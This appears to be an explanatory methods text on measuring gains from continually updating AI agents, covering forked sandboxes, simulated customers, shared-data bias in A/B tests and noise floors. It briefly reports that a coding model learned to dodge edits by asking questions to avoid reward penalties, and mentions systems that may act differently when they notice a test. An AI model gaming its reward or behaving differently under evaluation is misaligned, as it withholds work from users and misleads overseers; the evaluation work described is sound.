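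The score of 58 mixes two effects. The updating agent faced different tickets, and it also learned from tickets that another agent's behaviour had attracted, a mild version of the passive learning in the tandem experiments. To separate the effects, the evaluator can take the checkpoints the updating agent saved on its own stream and run them, with updates off, on the frozen copy's stream, using each day's checkpoint for that day's tickets. If they score 60, then 2 of the 4 points between 58 and 62 come from the updating agent learning on its own stream, and the other 2 come from that stream having tickets that suit it.

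### Forking the agent and its environment

Both copies have to begin in the same situation, which means starting several runs from one saved state of agent and environment.

1. **Save the agent's checkpoint** together with everything it works on, such as files, running programs, databases and simulated customers.
2. **Start many forks**, some with updates on and some with updates off.
3. **Isolate the forks**, so that a refund in one doesn't appear in another's database.
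4. **Send every fork the same outside inputs**, such as the same storm on the same day, and let everything else depend on what the agent does.
5. **Run each fork to the end**, recording its score on the stream and on the probe set.
6. **Repeat from other starting states**, because a gap that appears in December's state may not appear in June's.

Copying an agent's files is easier than copying its running programs. *DeltaBox* (2026) describes an agent's sandbox, the closed-off environment where it runs commands, as files plus the memory of running programs. Some widely used frameworks reset only the files, so they lose what the running programs held in memory. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) gives the example of a Python program connected to a database. Copying only the database leaves the program with out-of-date information about it, while copying only the program leaves both copies writing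 to the same database.

Several 2026 tools copy more of the environment. *TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) copies an entire running container (a packaged environment with its programs, memory, files and network connections) without administrator rights. Forked copies share memory until one of them changes it. In a test with chip-design software, saving the program's state and loading it into a new copy took 86.5 seconds, while forking took 1.03 seconds.

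That speed matters to an evaluator who forks at every ticket, but hardly at all to one who forks once and runs for a simulated month. The memory savings also shrink as the forks diverge. Six forked copies of a larger chip design used 72% less memory than separate copies immediately after the fork, but only 34% less after a few rounds of edits. Forks that run for a month will probably have much less in common.

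Remote services are harder to copy. *Planarian* (2026), by Guo, Chen and colleagues, saves local files and programs, and for a remote database it records how to undo each change. This is enough to restore an earlier state, but two forks running side by side would still be changing the same database. Planarian therefore blocks a forked sandbox from using the remote service unless the service can create separate branches, as some databases can. A shop's payment provider almost certainly can't, so the evaluator would need to replace it with a simulated one.

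Planarian also deliberately lets the agent remember failed attempts after the environment goes back to an earlier state. This helps the agent finish a task, but it would ruin a comparison because the second run would start with lessons from the first. An evaluator has to restore the agent's context and memory along with the environment.

Most of these tools are built for agents that try several solutions and keep the best one. In *Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026), the first branch to finish successfully cancels the others. An evaluator needs to keep every branch, including the failures, because counting only the successes would make a lucky agent look better than it is.

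Even a carefully copied environment may differ from the original. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026), a paper on training agents that operate graphical interfaces, describes a method that saves browser memory as well as files and starts many runs from one checkpoint. Restoring a checkpoint closes existing network connections, and the method compares screens and task results before and after. These comparisons can reveal a failed restoration, but they don't prove that the copies are identical or will behave identically. Forking a frozen copy several times shows how much runs diverge without any updates.

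### Environments that react

In some benchmarks, an agent's decisions have lasting effects. In *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026), an agent runs a simulated startup for a year, choosing contracts and paying staff, and poor decisions compound. Once its context fills up, the agent can keep information only in a scratchpad, and scratchpad use was the strongest predictor of success across 12 models. This is only a correlation, since better models may take more notes. Copying a simulated company halfway through the year and blocking note-taking in half the copies would measure how much the notes contribute.

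*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) simulates a company for 500 days, with delayed consequences that affect one another. Only three models ended their best runs with more than the initial $1 million, and every model did worse than a simple rule-based program. That program would be a useful extra control, because if an agent's score rises with updates but stays below the program's, the updates may only be correcting mistakes that the program avoids.

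*FM-Bench* (2026) has 15 models manage rival clubs for 20 seasons, and also runs a matching solo version without live competitors. The paper contrasts this setup with benchmarks that replay real markets, where an agent's trades can't move prices. In a shared league, an updating agent can gain at its frozen copy's expense, so the gap between them can be larger than either copy's change in a league of its own. Comparing the copies on their own streams requires a separate league for each, with the same opponents.

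### Simulated customers

Evaluators can't copy a real customer for each agent, so they usually have a language model simulate one. How much this distorts the measured gap between the two agents depends on how the simulated customers differ from real ones.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on retail customer-service tasks. An agent's success rate varied by up to 9 points depending on which model played the user. Simulated users made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones.

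*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users were more alike and more cooperative than the people. They gave more information at the start and objected less often when a conversation went wrong. Simulated users that also rated the agents often gave them higher marks than people did.

If a simulator raised both copies' scores by 9 points, the gap wouldn't change, but a simulator that affects one copy more than the other distorts the gap. Suppose the updating agent's main improvement is that it asks for a missing order number 95% of the time, compared with 60% for the frozen copy. A ticket has a 70% chance of being resolved with the number and a 10% chance without it. If 30% of real customers give the number unprompted, the frozen copy resolves 53.2% of tickets and the updating agent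 67.9%, a gap of 14.7 points. If 90% of simulated customers give it unprompted, the rates are 67.6% and 69.7%, a gap of 2.1 points.

*UserProxyBench* (2026) tests whether simulated users follow their instructions and finds that some give a phone number before the agent asks for it, invent facts about their situation, or end the conversation early. The most common failure barely affects the agent's score, so reading a sample of the conversations is a safer way to catch it than looking at the results.

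Simulated customers can also make the gap too large. An updating agent that learns from customers who seldom object may learn to offer vouchers to everyone, which will raise its score in simulation but not with real people. The shop can check for this by letting the agent learn with customers played by one model and testing it with customers played by another. If the gap mostly disappears, the agent has learned the first model's habits. The shop still needs a small test with real people before relying on the result.

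The simulated customers also need memories. If the simulator creates a new customer for every ticket, no customer can return to complain about last week's voucher, and the environment reacts to the agent only within a conversation. The experiment would then omit the lasting effects that policy regret includes but standard regret does not.

### Sandboxes for whole trajectories

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose making such experiments a standard part of evaluating systems that learn after release. Their "trajectory elicitation sandbox" runs many copies of a system in parallel through long series of sessions. The inputs can come from the evaluator, who may choose difficult or malicious ones, from simulated users and environments that react to the system, or from the system's own choices. Feedback can come from fixed rules, simulated people or the system's reflection on its own work.

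The sandbox is meant to map the states a system can reach and how likely ordinary use is to lead to them, and to collect examples for training a monitor. The monitor would use a deployed system's current state and upcoming inputs to predict how its abilities and behavior will change. The paper warns that a system might notice the test and behave differently. It is a proposal with no results from such a sandbox, and it names two obstacles that could defeat the plan.

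### Small differences that grow

The first obstacle is sensitivity to small differences. In a chaotic system, two almost identical states diverge exponentially, which is why weather forecasts fail after a couple of weeks even though the physics is well understood. If an agent behaves this way, no evaluator can match two copies closely enough to keep them from diverging.

If the difference between two copies' probe scores doubles every 50 tasks, a difference of 0.1 points becomes 10 points after about 330 tasks. Matching the copies ten times more closely at the start delays this by only about 170 tasks.

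Some evidence suggests that language models are sensitive to small internal changes. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026) reports that rounding errors can grow through a model's layers, although for some inputs the output doesn't change. *Chaos in reason* (2026) made small changes to a model's internal state during reasoning. At first the model produced the same words, and the internal difference stayed hidden or even shrank. Once a single word differed, the two lines of reasoning quickly diverged.

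These studies measure differences in numbers and text, which may not lead to differences in ability. Two replies to a customer may share no sentences and both resolve the complaint. Neither study tests what matters for an updating agent, which is whether a different reply leads it to learn a different lesson, and whether that lesson changes its behaviour on later tickets.

Pacchiardi and colleagues say that a single pair of diverging runs is enough to demonstrate chaos, and that no number of runs can rule it out everywhere. But if an agent chooses its words at random, two runs from the same state would diverge anyway, so one pair is not enough. An evaluator could check whether slightly altered forks end up further apart than identical forks do. If they don't, chance explains the divergence.

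### Several places to end up

The second obstacle is that a system may have several stable end states, or attractors, and settle into one of them depending on its early experience. If every run settles into the same state, the experiment provides no information about the others. The shop's agent might become a good generalist, or it might please a few refund customers in its first week, attract more of them, learn mostly from them and become poor at everything else. Customer feedback can make such a state harder to leave.

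Suppose 80% of the updating agent's forks end with a resolution rate of 66% and 20% end at 46%. The average is 62%, which gives the 12-point gap to the frozen copy's 50%, but an evaluator with one pair of runs would report a gain of 16 points four times out of five and a loss of 4 points otherwise. With five forks, the chance of seeing none that end at 46% is about 33%. If only 5% of runs ended badly, an evaluator would need 59 forks for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The average is the right figure for a company with hundreds of separately learning agents, but one with a single agent also needs to know about the 20% chance of ending at 46%.

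Forking at different times can show when the outcome is decided. If some forks from the first day end in one state and some in the other, but all forks from the tenth day of one run end in the same state, then something in the nine days between fixed the outcome.

The evidence on whether current agents get stuck is mixed. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) had models talk to copies of themselves and found that each model's conversations tended to end in a characteristic region of content. Repeating some conversations with three random seeds led back to similar regions. This supports the idea of stable end states, but each model returned to only one, which suggests its behavior is more predictable. Three seeds could easily miss a rarer second end state.

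*PATH-Bench* (2026) gave eight agents controlled sequences of helpful and harmful experience, with 30 matched sequences and five runs of each. When helpful experience followed harmful experience, seven of the eight agents had recovered by the next probe. When the order was reversed, five lost part of their earlier gain. Recent experience mattered most, so these agents didn't get stuck after a bad start. But the researchers chose the sequences, so a bad start couldn't lead an agent to more harmful experience. That could happen in a shop, where an agent is most likely to get stuck.

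### Objections, and what developers could do

Pacchiardi and colleagues don't think either obstacle is inevitable. They suggest that developers choose contractive update rules, which bring nearby states closer together. If each update shrank the difference between two copies by 10%, only about a tenth of it would remain after 22 updates, and a few forks would be enough to predict how the others would behave. Developers could also limit how much experience a system accumulates, or pause learning when its behaviour becomes hard to predict. Rewarding curiosity may take a system out of a bad end state, but it makes the system's path more sensitive to small differences.

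They also answer several objections. One is that no general-purpose learning system can avoid these obstacles. They accept that this may be true and say that only experiments can settle it, which is a reason to run sandboxes but not to expect them to work. To the objection that output filters are enough protection, they reply that a system may develop abilities or habits the filters weren't built to catch. Another objection is that developers already explore possible behaviour through fine-tuning and adversarial testing. They answer that current practice ignores the experience a system will have after release.

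The last objection is that evaluators should test the system fully after every learning step, as researchers in traditional online learning do. Pacchiardi and colleagues reply that this is impossible for a general-purpose system that learns separately from each user. That is convincing for an assistant with millions of personal memories, but a shop with one agent, one job and one update a night can test every update on its probe set. It can also use the forks to find out how its customers will respond, which the probes can't measure.

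## Running both copies in a live service

The shop will eventually want to compare its two copies on real customers, because simulated ones can make the difference between the copies look smaller or larger than it is. It can't duplicate a real customer, so it has to decide which copy answers whom. The two copies also still share the same order database, price list and customer base.

### Silent running, user splits and group splits

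In silent running, both copies receive every message, but the customer gets only one reply. Usually the updating agent answers and the frozen copy writes a draft that nobody sends. Both start from the same message and order record, so the evaluator can compare their first replies in pairs. The customer's next message responds to the updating agent, so later drafts show only how the frozen copy would continue a conversation the updating agent has been handling. Any refund the frozen copy issues has to go to a sandbox. Unsent drafts have no outcomes to measure, so people or a judge model must grade both copies' replies, ideally without knowing which copy wrote each one.

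The copies can also swap roles, with the frozen copy answering customers and the updating agent drafting replies. This protects customers from untested updates, but the updating agent then learns passively, from the frozen copy's interactions instead of its own.

In a user split, the shop assigns each customer at random to one copy for the whole test. If it assigned each ticket separately, a customer could get a voucher from one copy and complain about it to the other. A group split assigns whole groups, such as companies, so that colleagues who share files and advice all use the same copy.

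| Arrangement | What both copies share | Induced inputs | What the gap measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Every first message, and the records at that moment | All of them come from the copy that answers | The difference in reply quality on the answering copy's stream |
| Random split of users | Storms, tools, prices and, on average, the same mix of customers | Each copy gets its own customers' reactions, plus anything that leaks through shared files or between customers | The effect of updating at the test's share of traffic, close to the own-stream gap if little leaks |
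| Split by whole groups | The same, with the mix balanced less well because there are fewer groups | Each copy gets the reactions of whole groups | The same, plus effects that spread among colleagues |

### Training on the other copy's tickets

Suppose the updating agent handles 5% of the shop's 2,000 monthly tickets but trains on all 2,000. It then learns from 100 tickets it handled itself and 1,900 that the frozen copy handled. After a full launch, it would handle all 2,000 itself, so the test measures a different agent from the one the shop would launch. Training it on only its own 100 tickets avoids the frozen copy's influence but leaves it with very little to learn from.

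Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call this kind of error symbiosis bias. When two algorithms share training data, each algorithm's performance depends partly on data the other generated. In their simplified model, each user adds a fixed amount to what an algorithm learns, and the amount depends on which algorithm served that user.

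A version of that model shows the shop's options. Suppose a month of its own tickets would raise the updating agent's resolution rate by 12 points, and the agent learns half as much from a ticket the frozen copy handles as from one it handles itself.

| Updating agent's share of traffic | Gap if it trains on its own tickets | Gap if it trains on all tickets |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6 | 6.3 |
| 50% | 6 | 9 |
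| 100% (full launch) | 12 | 12 |

Both methods underestimate the gain from a full launch, and separate training data underestimates it more. The ranking would reverse if the agent picked up bad habits from the frozen copy's tickets. In practice, learning usually slows as data accumulates, so both methods would probably fall short by less than the table shows.

Brennan and colleagues studied recommendation systems in which both algorithms keep learning, so data leaks in both directions. A frozen copy doesn't train, so data leaks only from its tickets to the updating agent. Their field evidence comes from a large recommender that used an algorithm favouring recently published content in 25% of countries. In the other countries, engagement with recent content rose most where users had tastes similar to those in the treated countries. This fits the idea that data from the treated countries changed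 what the system recommended elsewhere, although Brennan and colleagues note that their before-and-after analysis isn't rigorous proof.

### Si's version of the problem

Si (2024), in *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests*, describes the loop in two lines. The model M at time t comes from applying a training procedure F to the previous model and the latest data D:

Mₜ = F(Mₜ₋₁, Dₜ₋₁)

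If a share p of users gets the treatment, the experiment's data is a mixture of treatment data and control data:

D_E = p × D_T + (1 − p) × D_C

The experiment aims to estimate the global treatment effect, which compares two scenarios that don't occur in the experiment. In one, everyone gets the treatment and the model trains only on the resulting data. In the other, everyone gets the control and the model trains only on the data from that. When the control is a frozen copy, the model never changes in the second scenario, so only the updating agent's training data needs correcting.

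Researchers have proposed three main remedies:

- **Separate training data.** Each model trains only on records from its own users. The price is a smaller training set, which makes the model worse and its results more variable.
- **Group randomisation.** Users who learn from or resemble one another get the same copy. In Brennan and colleagues' model, the remaining bias is proportional to the learning that still crosses between groups. If 30% of what the agent learns about one company's tickets comes from other companies, about 30% of the bias remains. The estimate is also less precise, since a test with 20 companies depends heavily on which ones get which copy.
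- **Weighted training.** Each model trains on all the records, but counts those it would have been more likely to produce itself more heavily.

Si's weight for a record with features X, when training the treatment model, is

weight = P(treatment produced it | X) / p

To estimate the probability, Si trains a classifier to predict from a record's features which algorithm produced it. The platform already has the correct label for every record, so there are plenty of training examples.

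Suppose the updating agent handles 5% of tickets about damaged parcels and asks for a photo on 60% of them, while the frozen copy handles the rest and asks on 20%. Photo requests by the updating agent then occur on 3% of all these tickets, and photo requests by the frozen copy on 19%. A ticket with a photo request therefore has a 3/22, or 13.6%, chance of coming from the updating agent. Dividing that by the agent's 5% share of traffic gives the ticket a weight of 2.7. A ticket without a photo request gets a weight of 0.51. Tickets with photo requests make up 22% of the total before weighting and 60% after, which is the share they would have if the updating agent handled everything.

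Si proves that these weights have the smallest average square of all weights that restore the right distribution, which keeps the variance low. In the photo example, 2,000 weighted tickets carry about as much information as 1,090 unweighted ones, compared with 100 if the agent trains only on its own tickets.

Weighting works only if the two copies' behaviour overlaps. If only the updating agent ever calls a supervisor, the shared log's only examples of such calls are its own few, each with a weight of 20. Si also assumes that the outcome depends on the features and not on which algorithm was responsible; if that fails, the classifier has to take the outcome into account too. For a language-model agent, the features would have to include the wording of the reply. A good classifier might then tell the copies apart by style and give the frozen copy's tickets weights near zero, which would in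 effect separate the training data again. Weighted training also suits agents that update their parameters better than agents that write notes, because notes have no training loss to weight.

### What the simulations found

Si simulated a video platform that chooses among 100 videos for each user, half of them short and half long. It scores each video by the predicted chance that the user will finish it and the predicted viewing time. The treatment gave slightly less weight to finishing, so it should have shown fewer short videos. Si ran 100 simulated tests with 1.28 million users each. The table gives the error in the estimated effect on the share of short videos, in percentage points. The last column comes from tests where both arms ran the same algorithm, so about 5% should have reported a difference.

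| Method | Average error, half of users treated | Spread between tests | Average error, 20% treated | Spread between tests | False alarms with identical arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted training | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 45% |
| Separate data | −0.3 | 1.5 | −1.9 | 2.0 | 94% |
| Shared data | 1.8 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 0.2 | 4% |
| No retraining in either arm | 1.1 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 6% |

When the two arms share data, the comparison gives the same wrong result almost every time, which makes the result easy to trust. A test with identical arms wouldn't reveal the error, because two identical algorithms produce the same kind of data.

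Training the two models on separate data gives a nearly correct estimate on average when half the users get the treatment, but not when only 20% do. It produces false alarms because the models drift apart by chance, while the usual standard error formula counts only the variation between users. Weighted training has the same problem to a lesser degree, with a false-alarm rate of 9% on viewing time, compared with 65% for separate data.

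The last row describes comparing two models without letting either train during the test. This gives stable results but misses the effect of training after launch. Testing a fixed checkpoint of the updating agent against the frozen copy has the same limitation. It measures what the agent has learned so far, which may be what the shop wants, but not what continued updating would add.

The remedies also make the service worse for users. With 20% of users treated, separate data lowered the treatment group's average score by about 0.5% compared with a full launch, and weighted training lowered it by less than 0.1%. Weighted training needs two full models and a classifier. Si used simple prediction models with about ten features, so these figures don't carry over directly to a language-model agent.

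Brennan and colleagues ran their own simulation, with 100 users, 1,000 items and four recommendation algorithms. In the worst cases, shared data made users appear to take up an algorithm's recommendations nearly ten times as often as they really did. Separate data and group randomisation both reduced the error, as did a stricter design that also gives each group of users its own set of items. Group randomisation reduced it least in the main comparison, but unlike the designs with less data, which sometimes created an error in the opposite direction, it didn't create one.

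### Tests since 2025

The most direct live test comes from *BAFF* (Oh, Youn and colleagues, 2026), a paper from an advertising company whose models choose an ad and bid for the space to show it. Its method shares only some of the data between the models. For each record from the other model, it computes what the model in training would have done, and keeps the record only if the two models' ads and prices are similar.

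In one simulation, the two models picked different ads in 80% of the records. Keeping only the 22% of the other model's records where both would have picked the same ad produced a model closer to an uncontaminated reference than sharing all the records or keeping the two sets separate.

In the live test, the reference model handled all traffic for two days and trained on its own records. It then split traffic equally with the older model for two days while both stayed fixed, which produced a mixed log. Finally, the reference and four other models, each trained on that log in a different way, took 20% of traffic each for three days. The cost per click in local currency was 19.58 for the reference, 9.73 for the model trained on all the data, 10.74 for the one trained on separate data, and 20.02 and 24.94 for the two filtered models.

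This ranking is weak evidence for filtering. The test covered one advertiser on one ad exchange, and every model's 95% interval overlapped the reference's. One filtered model's interval ran from 10.78 to 131.49. The model with separate data trained only on the reference's own records, yet its cost was also about half the reference's. Contamination can't explain that difference, so it came from either chance or the retraining itself.

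The shop could try the same idea by running the updating agent silently on the frozen copy's tickets and training it only on those where both would have made the same offer.

Separating more than the training data has another drawback. In *The Price of Isolation*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when each group of Snapchat viewers can see only its own group of creators. All groups ran the same algorithm, so any difference came from the design. With 10% of viewers in a group, cutting its share of creators from 70% to 10% lowered viewing time on newly discovered content by 12.3% and completed stories by 19.0%. The losses across the whole feed were about ten times smaller. In their model, a larger platform doesn't remove the loss if a few items suit a viewer far better than the rest. An agent that searches past cases may suffer a similar loss if the shop gives it only 5%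 of them, because the best match in a smaller set is usually worse.

Companies have also seen effects grow after launch. Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, report that a new thumbnail format at Roblox, a games platform, showed no significant effect in two rounds of tests but a positive one after each launch. They suggest that creators redesigned their thumbnails for the new format and that the recommender learned from the extra engagement. Changes to the ranking algorithm also did better after launch than in tests. Their paper gives no figures, and a comparison of results before and after a launch can include the effects of other changes, so these examples illustrate the problem more than they measure it.

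Shared data can also reverse which agent looks better. Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, study learners that choose repeatedly among a few options. Suppose an agent always makes the offer with the best record so far. On its own, it may settle on vouchers after a lucky start and never find out that refunds work better. If it shares data with an agent that tries every offer, it gets that information without making the failed offers itself, so it can look better than the agent it depends on. It would lose this source of information if it replaced the other agent in a full launch.

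One proposed check is to gradually give the apparent winner more traffic. If the average result over all users falls as its share grows, the test probably picked the wrong winner. The proofs behind this check cover two agents that both learn. A frozen copy that varies its offers would also give the updating agent information it didn't have to gather itself, so the check is worth making there too. The shop would need to allow for seasonal changes while the share grows.

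### What a split leaves in

Even with random assignment, the frozen copy's customers start the test used to whatever agent served them before, and some will still be adjusting weeks later. The shop can leave the first few weeks out of the main result, or report them separately if it wants to know how customers respond to the change. It should also keep each customer with the same copy, even after the customer opens a new account, if it can recognize them.

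Alternating the copies by week for all customers avoids splitting the training data between two groups of users at any one time, but it makes habits a bigger problem. A customer might get advice from the frozen copy on Sunday and act on it on Monday, when the result counts toward the updating agent. Demand also changes from week to week.

Shared files cause a subtler leak, especially with coding agents. Two developers may work in the same code repository, one with the updating agent and the other with the frozen copy. If the updating agent writes a guide to the project's conventions or adds useful tests, the frozen copy can use them too. For example, if the updates raise the updating agent's score by 12 points and the shared guide raises the frozen copy's score by 5, the measured gap is only 7. Splitting by repository or company avoids this if teams don't copy files to one another, but it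 can't prevent leaks through public code, help pages or the shop's own database.

Harm from the updating agent can also leak to the frozen copy. If the updating agent leaves badly structured files that only it can use well, the frozen copy's score falls and the gap widens, making the updates look more valuable than they are. If the files lower both copies' scores equally, the gap stays the same while the service gets worse. Comparing the frozen copy's live score with its score on the probe set in a clean environment would help reveal either kind of leak.

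### When the frozen copy goes out of date

A frozen copy gets worse in a changing business even though nothing in it changes. Its instructions may name a refund tool that no longer exists, or its memory may hold last season's prices. Suppose that after six months the updating agent resolves 62% of tickets and the frozen copy 41%. Engineers then correct the tool names and prices in the frozen copy, and it resolves 50%. Ordinary maintenance would therefore have closed 9 points of the 21-point gap.

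Those 9 points are a benefit of updating only if the alternative is an agent that nobody maintains, and most companies would fix a broken tool name within a day. A fairer control gets every correction that engineers would make anyway, at the same time as the updating agent, but nothing that the updating agent learned by itself. This takes discipline, because staff notice faults in the main agent much sooner than in a copy that serves few customers. A log of all manual changes lets engineers check that both copies received them.

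When maintenance is no longer enough, for example because the provider has retired the model, the shop has to refresh the frozen copy by taking a new snapshot of the updating agent. It should also do this when the frozen copy's service is too poor to give customers, or when the answer to the original question no longer affects any decision.

Refreshing the frozen copy resets the gap to zero, so the gap then reflects only later updates and misses any harm that built up before the refresh. If the agent began giving away too many refunds in March, a copy taken in April does the same, and the comparison can no longer detect the problem. The shop can keep the old checkpoint for the probe set and run both frozen copies side by side for a few weeks. If the new copy scores 6 points above the old one during the overlap, and the updating agent later moves 3 points ahead of the new copy, the total gain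 is about 9 points. That sum assumes the 6-point difference would have lasted as the tickets changed, and it becomes more uncertain with every refresh.

Companies already follow a similar routine for ordinary product changes. Spotify (2020) describes setting aside a new group of users each quarter, called a holdback, who get none of that quarter's experiments. At the end of the quarter, half the group receives all the successful changes and the other half serves as the control. Spotify's *Lesson 4* names the handover between quarters as the main difficulty. A quarter is a reasonable starting point for an agent too, with earlier refreshes if its tools change quickly.

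Spotify's *Holdout group* reports that changes that each did well in their own test have sometimes had a negative effect in combination, which is the reason to keep an old control. The same could happen to an agent that updates every night. Each version could be slightly better than the last on the measure that staff check, while the updates together make the agent worse for customers.

### How companies compared their new checkpoints

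Cursor's Tab feature suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. In Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*'s account, the model earns a reward when a user accepts a suggestion and a penalty when the user rejects it. In the simplified version, these are 0.75 and −0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. A suggestion with acceptance probability q then has an expected reward of

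0.75q − 0.25(1 − q) = q − 0.25

so the model does best by making suggestions only when q is above 25%.

The training method needs data from the current model, so Cursor releases each Tab checkpoint to users and collects their reactions, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Tab largely avoids the problem of the 5% share because the model in use produces its own training data.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than "the previous model", and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative and cover the same number of requests, accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). The improvement therefore came mostly from making fewer unwanted suggestions, which was Cursor's goal. Jain doesn't explain how Cursor ran the comparison or how old the previous model was.

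Cursor evaluated Composer with test suites and an A/B test, which also showed a 10.3% drop in response time. Comparing a checkpoint only with its immediate predecessor isn't enough, as one fault in Composer illustrates. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it got no penalty for code it didn't write. Its editing rate would have fallen sharply if staff hadn't noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward.

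If each checkpoint had edited 0.5% less often than the one before, with four releases a day, no single comparison would have looked alarming, but after 30 days and 120 releases the editing rate would have been 45% lower. Comparison with a frozen copy from the first day would have shown the whole decline and whether users had started asking for fewer edits.

RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, a guide to training a code-completion model on user reactions, recommends A/B testing the new model's acceptance rate against the original's and replacing the original if the new model's rate is higher. The original therefore serves as the control for only one decision.

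None of these accounts describes a frozen copy that kept running for weeks beside a model that continued to update. Cursor may have run one without writing about it, but the gains it published were measured against an earlier model or in an A/B test of unstated length, so they don't show how much months of continuous updating added.

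## Deciding whether the gap is real

Suppose the shop runs its two copies side by side for a month and the updating agent finishes 5 points ahead. Two frozen copies would also finish with different scores, because identical runs vary by chance. The shop therefore needs to know its noise floor, meaning how large a gap it would get without updates.

### Running two frozen copies against each other

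To measure the noise floor, the evaluator runs the planned comparison with a second frozen copy in place of the updating agent, keeping the software, budget and grader the same. Each run gives only one sample of the gap between the copies, so the evaluator repeats the test several times. If the gaps scatter around zero, their spread is the noise floor. If the same copy keeps scoring higher, the two setups differ in something other than updating, such as the version of a tool, and the evaluator has to remove that difference first.

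*Trace Evolution Bench* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) includes a version of this test. An agent running on DeepSeek V4 Pro attempted the same 40 bug-fixing tasks four times, with no updates in between. In three such series, its best and worst passes differed by 7.5, 5.0 and 12.5 points. With two other models, the difference ranged from 2.5 to 15 points.

Noise this large is normal for a test of 40 tasks. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) ran 12 agent configurations ten times each on 500 software problems. The standard deviation between identical runs was 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. Noise shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so 1.5 points on 500 tasks corresponds to about 5.3 points on 40. The highest and lowest of four passes would then typically differ by about 11 points, which is close to the 9.4-point average of the nine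 ranges in *Trace Evolution Bench*. Some benchmarks are steadier. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), which tests agents that use tools on images, three complete runs had standard deviations of 1.2 points for one model and 0.7 for another.

*Trace Evolution Bench* counts an updating agent as improved only if its gain, minus the frozen agent's change over the same rounds, exceeds the frozen agent's own range. Three methods that update an agent's instructions or notes passed this test in seven of nine comparisons on DeepSeek. Only three comparisons passed on the other two models, and no method passed in every series on all three models.

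Even the DeepSeek result is weaker than it looks. The frozen agent's score fell between its first and last pass in all three series, by 6.7 points on average, while the updating agents gained 4.4 points on average. The benchmark subtracts the frozen agent's change from the updating agents' change, which gives a gain of 11.1 points, 60% of it from the frozen agent's decline. The subtraction is right if something outside the agents, such as a change at the model's provider, lowered every score, but it inflates the result if the decline was chance. An agent that learned nothing would also pass the test roughly one time in six, if the chance variation in its scores follows a bell curve.

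A noise floor measured on frozen copies is probably too low for an updating agent, because memory can carry early luck into later tasks, as Ye and colleagues found on web-browsing tasks. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) judges some changes to an agent from a single run, using the spread of three baseline runs as the noise floor. It states that this assumes the changes don't alter the amount of noise, which isn't safe to assume for updates. Three runs also give a poor estimate of the noise, since the true standard deviation could plausibly be from half to six times the measured one.

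### Gaps in arms that never updated

EvoLink-Bench, the benchmark with Reset, Frozen and Evolving conditions, includes an accidental version of the test. Chen and colleagues ran some frameworks under the Evolving label even though those frameworks had no update procedure. Hermes had one but saved nothing. The table gives the Evolving score minus the Frozen score for each framework they audited.

| Model and framework | Did it save updates? | Gap on knowledge tasks | Gap on capability tasks |
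|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, DeepSeek Harness | No learner | +4.97 | +7.72 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, OpenCode | No learner | +2.32 | +6.00 |
| GLM-5.3, ZCode | No learner | +0.22 | +5.95 |
| GLM-5.3, OpenCode | No learner | +3.48 | −3.90 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, Hermes | Saved nothing | +6.35 | +13.85 |
| GLM-5.3, Hermes | Saved nothing | −2.21 | −0.04 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, Prime Agent | Yes | −6.74 | +14.77 |
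| DeepSeek V4 Flash, Adaptive Auto-Harness | Yes | +15.58 | +1.23 |
| GLM-5.3, Prime Agent | Yes | −7.90 | +0.88 |
| GLM-5.3, Adaptive Auto-Harness | Yes | +1.33 | +4.94 |

On the capability tasks, the six arms that saved nothing differ from their frozen arms by an average absolute gap of 6.2 points, compared with 5.5 for the four arms that did update. Prime Agent has the largest gap, 14.77 points, but that is less than a point above the gap of a framework that saved nothing. The knowledge tasks separate the groups better, with average gaps of 3.3 points for the arms that saved nothing and 7.9 for those that updated, but both of Prime Agent's gaps there are in favor of the frozen arm.

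The mixed software versions and unmatched budgets that Chen and colleagues warn about add to the chance variation in these gaps, and a careful comparison would probably have a lower noise floor. But the same faults affect the arms that did update, so their results need to exceed this higher floor.

### Counting streams instead of tasks

The independent unit is the stream, one complete run of the agent through its own sequence of tasks. The 2,000 tickets in a month-long stream are not independent, because what the agent stores while handling one ticket can affect how it handles later ones. If it stores a wrong rule about refunds on the third day, it may apply that rule to every later refund ticket.

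Take the earlier example in which 80% of the updating agent's runs resolve 66% of their tickets and the other 20% resolve 46%. The variance of one run's score, in squared percentage points, is

variance = 64 + 2,292 / 2,000 ≈ 65

The 64 is the variance between runs, and the second term is the variance from luck on individual tickets. Doubling the month's tickets to 4,000 only lowers the total variance to 64.6, while averaging two independent streams of 2,000 tickets halves it. One stream of 2,000 tickets gives about as much information about the average run as 36 unrelated tickets would.

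Statisticians measure this dependence with the intraclass correlation, the share of total variation that lies between groups. Here it is 64 / 2,356, or 2.7%, but with 2,000 tickets in each group even a small share matters. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) proposes the same statistic for reporting how consistent an agent is across repeated benchmark runs.

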